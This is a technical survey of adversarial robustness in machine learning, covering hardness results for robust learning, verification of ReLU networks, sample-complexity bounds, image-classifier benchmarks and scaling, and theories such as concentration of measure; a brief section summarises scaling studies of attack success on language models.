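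Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) proved in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* that halfspaces are efficiently robustly learnable, with no loss in the perturbation size, when some halfspace makes no robust errors and the adversary's limit applies to each coordinate separately (the ℓ∞ norm).

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extended this to many other kinds of perturbation. The weights that correctly classify every allowed perturbation of every training example form a convex set. If the current weights are outside this set, an attack finds a perturbed example that they misclassify. That example gives a linear inequality that all weights in the set satisfy and the current weights violate. The ellipsoid method uses these inequalities to narrow down where the set can lie, and finds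 weights in it after polynomially many steps.

The method requires a fast procedure that checks whether a point is an allowed perturbation and, if it isn't, returns a hyperplane separating it from the allowed ones. The set of perturbations doesn't have to be convex, because a halfspace that classifies all of them correctly also classifies their weighted averages correctly. The result can therefore cover image rotations if such a procedure exists. Conversely, Montasser and colleagues show that an approximate version of this procedure is necessary even to compute a halfspace's robust error efficiently.

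An efficient algorithm can also handle some label noise. If each label is flipped independently with the same probability η < ½, it can reach a robust error of η + α for any small α. This holds for every ℓp norm, including Euclidean length (p = 2) and ℓ∞. No halfspace can be expected to have an error below η, since even the true one disagrees with the flipped labels.

With arbitrary noise, learning halfspaces is intractable even without an adversary. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore relaxed the goal. For example, the learner has to withstand only 90% of the perturbation size, and its robust error may be 1.1 times that of the best halfspace, plus α. The inputs must have norm at most 1. For d-dimensional inputs, the running time then depends on the norm:

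- For a fixed p from 2 upwards, it is 2^O(1/ε²) times a polynomial in d/α.
- For ℓ∞, it is d^O(1/ε²) times a polynomial in 1/α.

Ignoring constants, with d = 1,000 and ε = ½, the first factor is 2⁴ = 16 and the second is 1,000⁴ = 10¹².

The difference comes from the number of mistakes an online learner makes before it finds a good halfspace. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random example that the current halfspace misclassifies and passes it to the learner, but the example's label may be noise. If the learner may need M corrections, the chance that all M labels are correct is exponentially small in M, so the algorithm has to restart exponentially many times. M is proportional to 1/ε² for fixed p but to (log d)/ε² for ℓ∞, so for ℓ∞ the number of restarts grows as a power of d.

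Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that no proper learner can do much better for ℓ∞, assuming that even approximating 3SAT closely takes exponential time. This bound applies if the learner may lose only a sufficiently small constant fraction of the perturbation size, even if its error may be 1.5 times the best possible. Proper learning is therefore harder under the usual rule for images, which allows a small change to every pixel, than under a limit on Euclidean distance. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) leaves open how hard the problem is for improper learners.

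### Quadratic rules

A degree-2 threshold function outputs "yes" when a quadratic polynomial in the inputs is positive. Without an adversary, such functions are easy to learn by adding pairwise products of the inputs as extra inputs.

Attacking a quadratic rule is hard, though, because the best shift for one coordinate depends on the others, whereas in a halfspace the adversary can choose each shift separately. Suppose the adversary wants to raise a score that contains −z₁z₂ − z₂z₃ − z₁z₃, where the z's are the shifts. Every pair of shifts should have opposite signs, but at least two of the three must share a sign. With many coordinates, the adversary has to divide the shifts into a positive group and a negative group so that as many of the pairs in the score as possible are split. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

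This alone doesn't make robust learning hard, because a learner that receives only one labelled point can output a constant function, which no perturbation can fool. So Awasthi and colleagues build a list of about n² labelled points that forces any correct quadratic rule to be close to a particular polynomial. A robust rule exists if that polynomial stays small under the allowed shifts, but not if it can become large enough. An efficient learner would therefore distinguish the two cases, which is NP-hard.

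An efficient algorithm can succeed if it only has to get the perturbation size approximately right. Awasthi and colleagues use semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, to either find an adversarial input within about √(log n) · ε, where n is the number of inputs to the classifier, or prove that none exists within ε. Using this attack in training gives an efficient learner. If some quadratic rule makes no errors under perturbations of size up to ε, the learner finds one that withstands perturbations of up to about ε/√(log n). For images with 784 pixels, that is about 2.6 times smaller than ε, ignoring constants.

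Unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a quadratic rule with robust error below ε, for any fixed ε < ¼, if the rule must withstand perturbations of the full size. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the problem remains hard even if the rule only has to withstand perturbations that are smaller by a factor of some small power of log n.

So requiring robustness can make an easy problem NP-hard, even for a class that nobody designed to be hard. But as with three-neuron networks, the proof covers only proper learners and uses a contrived list of points.

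### Conjunctions and flipped bits

For bit strings, whether robust learning is feasible can depend on how many bits the adversary may flip. Gourdeau and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, which are ANDs of unnegated bits, using the exact-in-the-ball definition of robust error. On uniformly random n-bit inputs, efficient robust learning is possible if the adversary may flip at most a constant times log n bits. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no algorithm succeeds with polynomially many examples.

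For example, suppose the true function is one of two conjunctions of 40 bits each, with no bits in common. A random input satisfies each with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A million random examples will almost certainly all be negative, whichever conjunction is the true function. But at least half of all inputs have 20 or more ones among the second conjunction's bits. On those inputs, an adversary can make the second conjunction true by flipping at most 20 bits, while the first almost always stays false. The two functions then disagree, so any hypothesis has a robust error of at least about ¼ against one of them.

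If the adversary can flip only about log n bits, a learner can robustly learn both short and long conjunctions. It sees enough positive examples of a short conjunction to identify it exactly. So few inputs are within that many flips of satisfying a much longer one that always answering "negative" is good enough.

More computing power doesn't help here because the learner lacks information. A learner that could choose which inputs to have labelled would need only n of them. It would start with all ones, set one bit at a time to zero and check whether the label changes.

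The result also depends on the definition of robust error. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the 40-bit example is trivial. A classifier that always answers "negative" has a robust error of 2⁻⁴⁰, because its answer matches the original label of nearly every input and no perturbation can change it. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, if the distribution may be arbitrary, a single bit flip is enough to make robust learning impossible for every class except trivial ones, which have at most two functions that disagree on every input.

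Gourdeau and colleagues also give a short proof of computational hardness that holds for both definitions. The construction resembles Degwekar and colleagues' task with a pseudorandom function, but it works with any class that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. One fragile bit holds the label, and the code repeats each of the remaining bits 2k + 1 times, which is enough to withstand k flips.

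An efficient robust learner would also learn the original class, because its classifier has to predict the correct label even when the label bit is wrong. As in the earlier task, all the difficulty comes from the original learning problem.

### Attacking and verifying ReLU networks

Attacking a single ReLU network at a single input is already hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking certain linear properties of such networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi extended this result to adversarial inputs in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023).

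The proof turns a 3SAT formula with n variables into a network with n inputs. The original input is ½ in every coordinate, and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to ½. A value above ½ stands for "true" and any other value for "false". The network outputs 0 at the original input. Everywhere else, it outputs 1 if these truth values satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. An adversarial input therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

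Digital inputs have limited precision, so a network can do this rounding with two ReLUs per input. If different values are at least μ apart, then (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ))/μ is 0 when x is zero or negative and 1 when x is positive.

An adversarial input is a short proof that a network is fragile, since anyone can check it by running the network on it, so the attack problem is in NP. Proving that no adversarial input exists is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, so a robust network may have no short proof of its robustness. Under cryptographic assumptions, it can even be infeasible to detect that a network is fragile.

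Exact verifiers are built to solve the problem anyway. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed pattern, so finding the nearest adversarial input for that pattern is easy. But if k ReLUs could be either on or off, there are up to 2^k patterns, and the verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

Marro and Lombardi ran the exact verifier MIPVerify on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, which classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The full experiment, including test runs and ordinary attacks, took about 45,000 core-hours for roughly 41,000 image-network pairs, or about one core-hour per pair. The verifier could not determine the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input for about 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs. These networks were small even in 2023, and newer verifiers may handle larger ones.

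Faster verifiers compute only a lower bound on this distance. If the bound is above ε, the network is robust at that input. If it isn't, the network may or may not be robust there.

### Robust training as a choice against every perturbation

Attacking a network means finding one perturbation that works against given weights, whereas robust training means finding weights against which no perturbation works. A toy example is a network with two adjustable weights, a and b, and one bit u that the attacker controls. All three are 0 or 1, and the network makes an error exactly when (a OR u) AND (b OR NOT u) is true.

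| Weights a, b | u = 0 | u = 1 | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| 0, 1 | Correct | Error | No |
| 1, 0 | Error | Correct | No |
| 1, 1 | Error | Error | No |

Attacking the network means looking for an error in a single row, and verifying it means checking that the row has no errors. Training it robustly means looking for a row without errors, and in this example only the first row qualifies. With 100 such weights and 100 bits, the table has 2^100 rows and 2^100 columns. A single cell is enough to prove that a row contains an error, but proving that a row is robust requires showing that all 2^100 of its cells are correct.

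Problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Most theorists believe that the hardest of them would stay intractable even if a computer could solve every NP problem in a single step. Marro and Lombardi proved that making a ReLU network robust at even one input is among these hardest problems.

They suggest that this gap helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. As evidence, they note that logic puzzles of the form in the table are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems.

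But attack and robust training are both intractable in the worst case, so the gap between them doesn't explain why attacks on real networks are easy. The proof also depends on letting the trainer choose only certain weights, each 0 or 1, with the rest of the network fixed. A trainer who could choose every weight freely could make the network constant, which would be perfectly robust but useless. Only the restriction rules out this solution, because Marro and Lombardi's problem doesn't require any accuracy. Ordinary training rules it out by requiring the network to classify the data correctly, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

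### Why gradient attacks usually succeed

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the input a little in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within the allowed limit. It isn't guaranteed to find an adversarial input when one exists, but it and similar attacks often come close to the best possible result. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven simple attacks with their exact verifier. On average, the nearest adversarial input the pool found was about 4% farther from the original input than the true nearest one for digits, and 2% farther for photographs. A faster version of the pool did about as well and took around eight hours on a desktop computer.

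These averages exclude images for which the verifier could not determine the exact distance, and the attacks may do worse on those. Awasthi and colleagues found more misses on a larger network. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to resist perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, then tested 800 digits on which projected gradient descent had failed. Their semidefinite programming attack fooled the network on 244 of them, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness.

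The hard networks in the NP-hardness proof differ from trained ones in two ways that matter to an attacker. They round each input value, so their output is constant almost everywhere and the gradient gives no direction to follow. The formula they encode may also have only one solution among 2^n assignments. A trained network's output usually changes gradually with the input, and many different perturbations may fool it, though an attacker needs only one. These differences explain why the worst case is a poor guide to how hard trained networks are to attack, but they don't prove that gradient attacks must succeed.

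Theory also shows that some attacks are easy. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that if the coordinates of the inputs are independent, an efficient attacker can find adversarial inputs by changing only a vanishing share of the coordinates. But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the result doesn't cover small changes to every pixel.

### Using hardness as a defence

If finding adversarial inputs is hard, a defender may be able to exploit this. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack does so by attacking every input it receives. If it finds a point within distance ε that the classifier labels differently, it flags the input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Suppose an adversary has moved a correctly classified input x to a misclassified point x′ within distance ε. Then x is within distance ε of x′ and is labelled differently, so an exact attack on x′ will always find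 such a point and flag x′.

To get past this defence, an adversary has to move farther than ε and find a misclassified point whose whole neighbourhood has the same wrong class. The adversary again needs one choice that works against every reply. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding it is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, whereas the defender's exact attack is only NP-hard.

However, Counter-Attack must solve an NP-hard problem for every input, which takes a lot of computation, and with a fragile classifier it will also flag most genuine inputs. Its protection beyond ε also holds only in the worst case. Gradient attacks succeed despite worst-case hardness, so a similar shortcut might defeat Counter-Attack.

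Cryptography can provide hardness on typical inputs. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* starts with any classifier that is accurate but fragile when an adversary may change a few coordinates, and uses digital signatures to build a new task. The new task attaches a short signature to every input, and the new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An adversary who changes the original part of the input must also forge a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do. An adversary with unlimited time could find a valid signature by trying all of them, and replacing the signature counts as a small change because signatures are short.

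The classifier also needs a public key to check each signature. Every example comes with a fresh key, so the adversary might try to replace it with another key and sign the altered input. To prevent this, the construction encodes the key with an error-correcting code, so replacing it would take more changes than the adversary is allowed to make.

A second construction gives a classifier that never rejects inputs. An efficient adversary almost never fools it, but an adversary with unlimited time can make it err about half the time.

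If inputs are easy to generate, a classifier can be safer against efficient adversaries than against ones with unlimited computing power only if some NP problems are hard on average. Ordinary photographs don't come with signatures that a classifier could check, and it is still unknown whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers in a similar way.

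## Would more data remove adversarial inputs, as it eased ordinary training?

Extra examples can make an intractable learning problem tractable, as they do for halfspaces over sparse inputs, and they might do the same for robust learning. Robust learning might also need more examples simply because a small sample doesn't contain the information a robust classifier depends on. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued for this second possibility in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a month before Bubeck and colleagues proposed the computational explanation.

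### Two Gaussians

Schmidt and colleagues study a simple task with two classes. The positive class has a list of d means, θ, with entries of typical size 1, and the negative class has the list −θ. An input is its class's list plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry. The noise may have a standard deviation as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), so that no single entry reliably indicates the class, but a classifier can combine the evidence from all d entries.

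For ordinary learning, one example is enough. The learner uses a positive example, or a negative one with its signs reversed, as the weights of a linear classifier. If inputs have d = 3,072 coordinates, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each coordinate has a mean of 1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation 4, this classifier is wrong on about one input in 2,000.

Now let an adversary shift every entry by up to 0.5. A positive input has an average score of 3,072, and the worst shift lowers it by half the sum of the weights' absolute values. Most of that sum comes from noise in the one example, so averaging several examples helps:

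| Examples averaged | Average score | Largest drop from the shift | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | About 5,050 | 98% |
| 5 | 3,072 | About 2,530 | 12% |
| 10 | 3,072 | About 2,010 | 0.2% |

If inputs are 16 times longer, the model allows twice as much noise. One example is still enough for ordinary learning, but averaging away twice the noise takes four times as many examples. In general, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows in proportion to ε²√d. For a small colour image, √d is about 55. This is a scaling factor, not a count of the examples needed, and ten are enough in the table.

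No learning method can reduce this growth by more than a factor of log d. Given the examples, a learner's best guess for the means is some list z. As far as the learner can tell, a new positive input is noise around z, and a new negative input is the same noise around −z. With few examples, every entry of z is smaller than ε, so the adversary can subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then look like the same noise around zero, and the expected robust error is about ½. The same two shifts work against every classifier, so unlimited computing time doesn't help.

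The theorem is compatible with the bound of Bubeck and colleagues, which shows that the amount of data needed is not exponential in many cases but can still be polynomial, such as √d.

How much data robust learning needs also depends on the task. In a second model, inputs are lists of 1s and −1s that agree with their class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for ordinary learning, and robust linear classifiers again need about √d, ignoring logarithms. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to 1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so it can learn robustly from one example. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer to their networks, the networks needed far fewer of these images to learn robustly. The layer made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

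Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real image collections. To reach any given accuracy, robust learning needed many more images than ordinary learning. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

Training found weights that let their CIFAR-10 network withstand attacks on essentially all its training images. The network withstood attacks on only 47% of test images, the best published result at the time, although it classified about 87% of unaltered ones correctly. Its success on the training images is consistent with computational hardness, because a network can also memorise Eve's decrypted messages without learning to decrypt new ones. Either a shortage of data or a hard learning problem would produce this failure to extend robustness to new images.

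### Bounds that hold for every distribution

The two-Gaussian theorem concerns one kind of data, whereas PAC learning covers every distribution. Its bounds depend on the VC dimension of a class, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever perturbations the adversary may use, but sometimes only by an improper learner.

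An example with 3m points, whose true labels are all positive, shows why. Each classifier in the class has a flaw at m of these points, meaning it wrongly calls one perturbation of the point negative. No two classifiers share a flaw, and the class has a VC dimension of only 1. Suppose the data come from 2m of the points, chosen so that one classifier has no flaws there. After m examples, a proper learner can avoid classifiers with flaws at the points it has seen. But whichever classifier it then picks has m flaws among the other points, and the learner can't tell which of those points will come up. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough for a proper learner. A majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem, because at most one of them is wrong at any perturbation.

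When some function in the class makes no robust errors, Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound grows only linearly with the VC dimension v. Montasser (2026) had independently proved the same bound shortly before, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. Hanneke and Shaeiri also showed that, when every function makes some robust errors, about (v + log(1/δ))/α² examples are enough to come within α of the best one, which again matches ordinary PAC learning up to a constant factor.

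Both methods find the function with the fewest robust errors on each of several parts of the data, then take a vote among these functions. If a perfect function exists, each of these functions makes no errors on its own part, so it can err only on examples missing from that part. If the vote failed on many left-out examples, the functions' errors would therefore reveal a lot about which examples were missing. But functions from a class of small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of error patterns. Hanneke and Shaeiri deduce that if we leave out each example in turn and train the vote on the rest, the vote fails on at most 60v of the left-out examples. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, that is at most 1%.

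Whether these methods are efficient depends on how hard it is to find the function with the fewest robust errors. The vote needs only a random selection of the subsets of examples. Montasser's method needs a number of these searches roughly proportional to the dual VC dimension, a related measure that equals v for halfspaces and is polynomial in v for threshold networks. For some classes, the dual VC dimension is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. He proves that for such classes, a learner that relies on these searches can't succeed with fewer searches, however many examples it has.

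Robust learning is therefore efficient if a perfect function exists, a single search is efficient, and the dual VC dimension is moderate. Halfspaces meet these conditions. For quadratic rules, the search is NP-hard, and the new theorems do not change that.

The 2026 bounds compare worst cases, so they do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues' result for two Gaussians. Halfspaces in 3,072 dimensions have a VC dimension of about 3,072. Ignoring constants, ordinary learning to within 1% error can therefore take about 300,000 examples on the least favourable distribution, and robust learning takes no more than that. On the two Gaussians, ordinary learning needs unusually few examples, and robust learning needs more, but still far fewer than the worst case. Photographs also seem much easier to learn than the worst case. Robust learning on them could therefore need a lot of extra data, as with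 the two Gaussians, and this would be consistent with both theorems.

### Robust accuracy on images

Most researchers compare robust image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores them with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that this score is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find adversarial inputs that these four miss.

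The usual test on CIFAR-10 lets the adversary change every colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images had 0% accuracy under attack. The most robust networks use adversarial training, which attacks the training images throughout training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used this method to set a record of 73.71% accuracy under attack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

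ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and its standard perturbation is half the size. The robust models compared in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) reach between 26% and 64% on ImageNet.

| Images | Largest change allowed | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Record of Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
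| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The second row looks much better mainly because the adversary is weaker. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, more than three times the limit in that row.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, CIFAR-10 models robust to changes of up to 8/255 were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on these images than ordinary models of the same architecture.

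### What more images and computing have bought

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add images from generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and varied how realistic the images were. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss (a combined measure of its mistakes on unaltered and attacked images) from the number of parameters N and the number of images D. With perfectly realistic images, one of these has the form

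loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

Larger networks reduce the first term and more images the second, but neither affects E. With less realistic images, E is higher.

According to the formulas, the previous record-holder was too large for the compute used to train it and had trained on too few images. A network with less than a third as many parameters then beat it by about one percentage point with the same training compute. The network that set the 73.71% record beat the previous record by about three points. Its training took over 10^21 arithmetic operations and used 500 million images, most of them generated.

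Even with unlimited realistic images, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90%, and getting there would take roughly 10^30 operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Going from about 74% to 90% would take nearly a billion times more computing, a gain of less than two points for every tenfold increase. Because the forecast extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, its details are not very reliable. Three ways of fitting the data gave similar results, but all of them describe one type of network and one training method.

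Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people would do better. Three team members classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the record network, and they were about 25 percentage points less accurate than on the unaltered versions. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the level where the forecast flattens out.

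This is a rough estimate from three people who knew the project, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The images are more informative. Bartoldson and colleagues used answers from the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, because they no longer showed a recognisable object of the labelled class. Some clearly showed an object of a different class. For example, a horse had come to look like another animal.

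The assumption of truth proximity fails on those images, since the perturbation has arguably changed the true label. Giving them the original label doesn't make a network more robust in any useful sense. Without the invalid images, the record network scores 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. So the test exaggerates the problem, but a gap of about 17 points remains.

Ordinary training on more photographs seems to help less than adversarial training on generated ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data was associated with a 3.2% reduction in the success of attacks, and ten times more parameters with a 13.4% reduction. At the rate for data, the 18,000-fold range in the number of images would account for a reduction of only about 13%. These tests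 used image corruptions and attacks that had no access to the networks' weights, so the percentages aren't comparable with AutoAttack scores.

### Language models

There is no agreed perturbation size for language models. An attacker can usually rewrite the whole prompt, so the share of successful attacks depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Studies of scale have given mixed results.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures that effort by the amount of computation used. It compares the 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Larger versions were harder to attack in some ways but not in others. This agrees with Howe and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models aren't consistently more robust, while attackers who use more computation do predictably better.

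Reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training, do not consistently become more robust with size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests three of them, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of human or automated comparisons between answers, 26 million. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack succeeded more often as model size increased. None of the three is known to have had adversarial training.

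Adversarial training can change how robustness depends on scale. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studies networks that search for relevant documents. After ordinary training, their robustness to attacks followed no clear trend as models and datasets grew. After adversarial training, their robustness was higher at every scale and improved smoothly with both model and dataset size. This result comes from one task and one training method, but if it holds more widely, extra data and parameters reliably improve robustness only when the training method targets it.

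*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that giving a model more compute when it answers can be a worthwhile way to make it more robust. This is plausible in theory, because a robust classifier may exist but take a long time to evaluate. However, the hardness theorems for improper learning still apply to slower predictors, as long as they run in polynomial time. An attacker can also use more compute, so a lower success rate at a fixed level of attack compute may only mean that successful attacks now require more of it.

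### What slow progress can show

A shortage of data probably isn't the main reason for the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, and its robust accuracy of 71.7% beat the previous record. A generator trained only on the 50,000 original training images can't add information about the classes beyond what those images and its own design contain. It can only put that information in a form that is easier to learn from. So the original dataset held more robust information than earlier training had extracted, and earlier results were limited at least partly by method or computing.

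That leaves computational hardness as a possible explanation. On the scaling curve, gaining 16 points takes a billion times more computing, which one might expect from either an intractable problem or a poor algorithm. The scaling study does not rule out that someone will find a much better algorithm, as happened for ranking from noisy comparisons. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs better training algorithms and architectures.

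The perturbation rule also accounts for part of the curve. If an allowed change can make about 7% of the test images no longer belong to their original class, accuracy must level off below 100%, no matter how easy robust learning is.

More fundamentally, such curves can't settle the matter because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and every point on the CIFAR-10 curve comes from images of the same size. A total of 10^30 operations at 3,072 colour values could come from an algorithm that takes d^9 steps for d colour values, which counts as efficient, or from one whose running time is exponential in d. Telling them apart would require measuring how much computation a fixed level of robustness takes as the images get larger, with task difficulty and the visibility of the perturbations held constant. Even an exponential result would apply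 only to the algorithm tested. An efficient method that matched human robustness would be much more decisive, because it would refute the computational explanation for that task.

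## Which other explanations account for adversarial inputs without computational hardness?

Computational hardness can explain adversarial inputs only on tasks where a robust classifier is hard to find. Trained networks also have adversarial inputs on a task where such a classifier is trivial to find. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. One network made no mistakes on millions of random test points. But when Gilmer and colleagues moved points a short way along their own sphere, which can't change the true label, they found points that the network misclassified.

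A much simpler rule compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15. This rule makes no mistakes on either sphere, and no change smaller than 0.15 alters its answer, even if it moves the point off the sphere. A learner given the sum of the squared coordinates as an input can find this rule from a few examples. So adversarial inputs can occur without computational hardness.

A network that applies the rule with unequal weights can be accurate here and still fragile. Suppose it adds up the squared coordinates with a weight of 1.3 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest, and answers "outer" when the total exceeds 1. A typical inner point scores 0.9 and a typical outer point about 1.52, so the network classifies both correctly. It gets only about 3 in 100,000 inner points wrong. But if an adversary moves a typical inner point by about 0.13 along the sphere, towards the coordinates with the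 larger weight, its score rises above 1 and the network misclassifies it.

### Concentration of measure

On a sphere in many dimensions, almost every point is close to any set that covers a fixed share of the sphere. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In 500 dimensions, if a classifier misclassifies 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1, a typical point lies at most about 0.10 from an error, wherever the errors are. With an error rate of one in a million, the distance is at most about 0.21, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. In 50,000 dimensions, these distances to an error are ten times smaller. Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound of this kind and found that their trained networks came close to it.

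Later theorems cover many other distributions. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that if the inputs concentrate strongly enough, every classifier with some ordinary errors has adversarial inputs near most points. Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for ordinary errors. Their theorem concerns inputs in the unit cube, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class whose probability density is at most U, and a classifier that assigns this class less than half of the cube. The share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, or that a perturbation of length ε can push into another class, is at least

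1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of inputs. By comparison, two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 23 apart.

Photographs may escape this bound because they fill only a tiny part of the cube, which makes U enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this on pictures of seeds and food and on computer-generated images. For each class, they measured the volume of a box that contained all its images. At 32 × 32 pixels, the average box for a type of seed took up about 10^−1067 of the cube, and the share was far smaller at higher resolutions. The researchers also describe the spheres result as covering even an optimal classifier, but the distance rule is an exception because it makes no errors,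 so no point can be close to one.

With boxes this small, the bound is uninformative unless the adversary changes a typical pixel by about half its range. Real attacks need changes of around 1% or less. The volume estimates are rough because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, but they would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the bound to apply to changes that small.

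A small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart. But it does remove the main theoretical reason to think that no robust classifier exists for photographs. The robustness of human vision is also evidence against concentration as the explanation, because concentration would limit every classifier, including human vision.

Dimension still matters in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to several sizes and trained separate networks on each size. For one adversarially trained network on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images was 30 times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64, while the Euclidean length of the change stayed at about 3. The adversary could spread a similar total change over many more pixels, much as many small shifts add up in the linear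 classifier.

### Networks with random weights

Adversarial inputs exist even before training. Suppose a network has random weights, the sign of its output is its answer, and each of the d input coordinates has a size of about 1. The output then typically has a size of about 1, and its gradient with respect to the input has at least some constant length, however large d is. If the gradient hardly changes nearby, a step of constant length along it can reverse the sign. The input has a length of about √d, so the step is of order 1/√d relative to the input. For a photograph with 150,528 values, 1/√d is about 0.26%.

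In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) turned this argument into a proof for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in an image. A single gradient step changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof requires the number of layers to be fixed and the neurons to be smooth, which rules out ReLUs. Daniely and Shacham proved a similar result for fully connected ReLU networks in 2020, but only for networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before. By 2023, Montanari and Wu had removed all conditions on width.

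*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) shows that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, but gives no method for finding the perturbation. The proof applies concentration of measure to rotations of the input. Rotating an input doesn't change how likely a random network is to respond to it in a given way, and the network typically gives each of its two answers on a sizeable share of the rotated inputs. Concentration then implies that a small rotation can change the answer.

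These theorems don't depend on any task, so they can't explain why some tasks would be harder to learn robustly than others. They also concern untrained networks, and training might remove the weakness.

### What gradient training prefers

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that training can itself produce fragile networks even when robust ones exist. Their simplest example has d training inputs in d dimensions, where input i is √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. Half of the inputs are labelled positive and half negative.

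Two networks with one ReLU per input both fit these data, with an output of 1 on every positive input and −1 on every negative one. In the robust network, each neuron has a negative bias, so it stays well below its threshold on every input except its own. The fragile network has weights half as large and no biases, which leaves every other neuron exactly at its threshold. For d = 10,000, they compare as follows:

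| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's weighted sum, with bias, on its own input | 1 | 1 |
| Its weighted sum, with bias, on any other input | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 20,004 | 10,001 |
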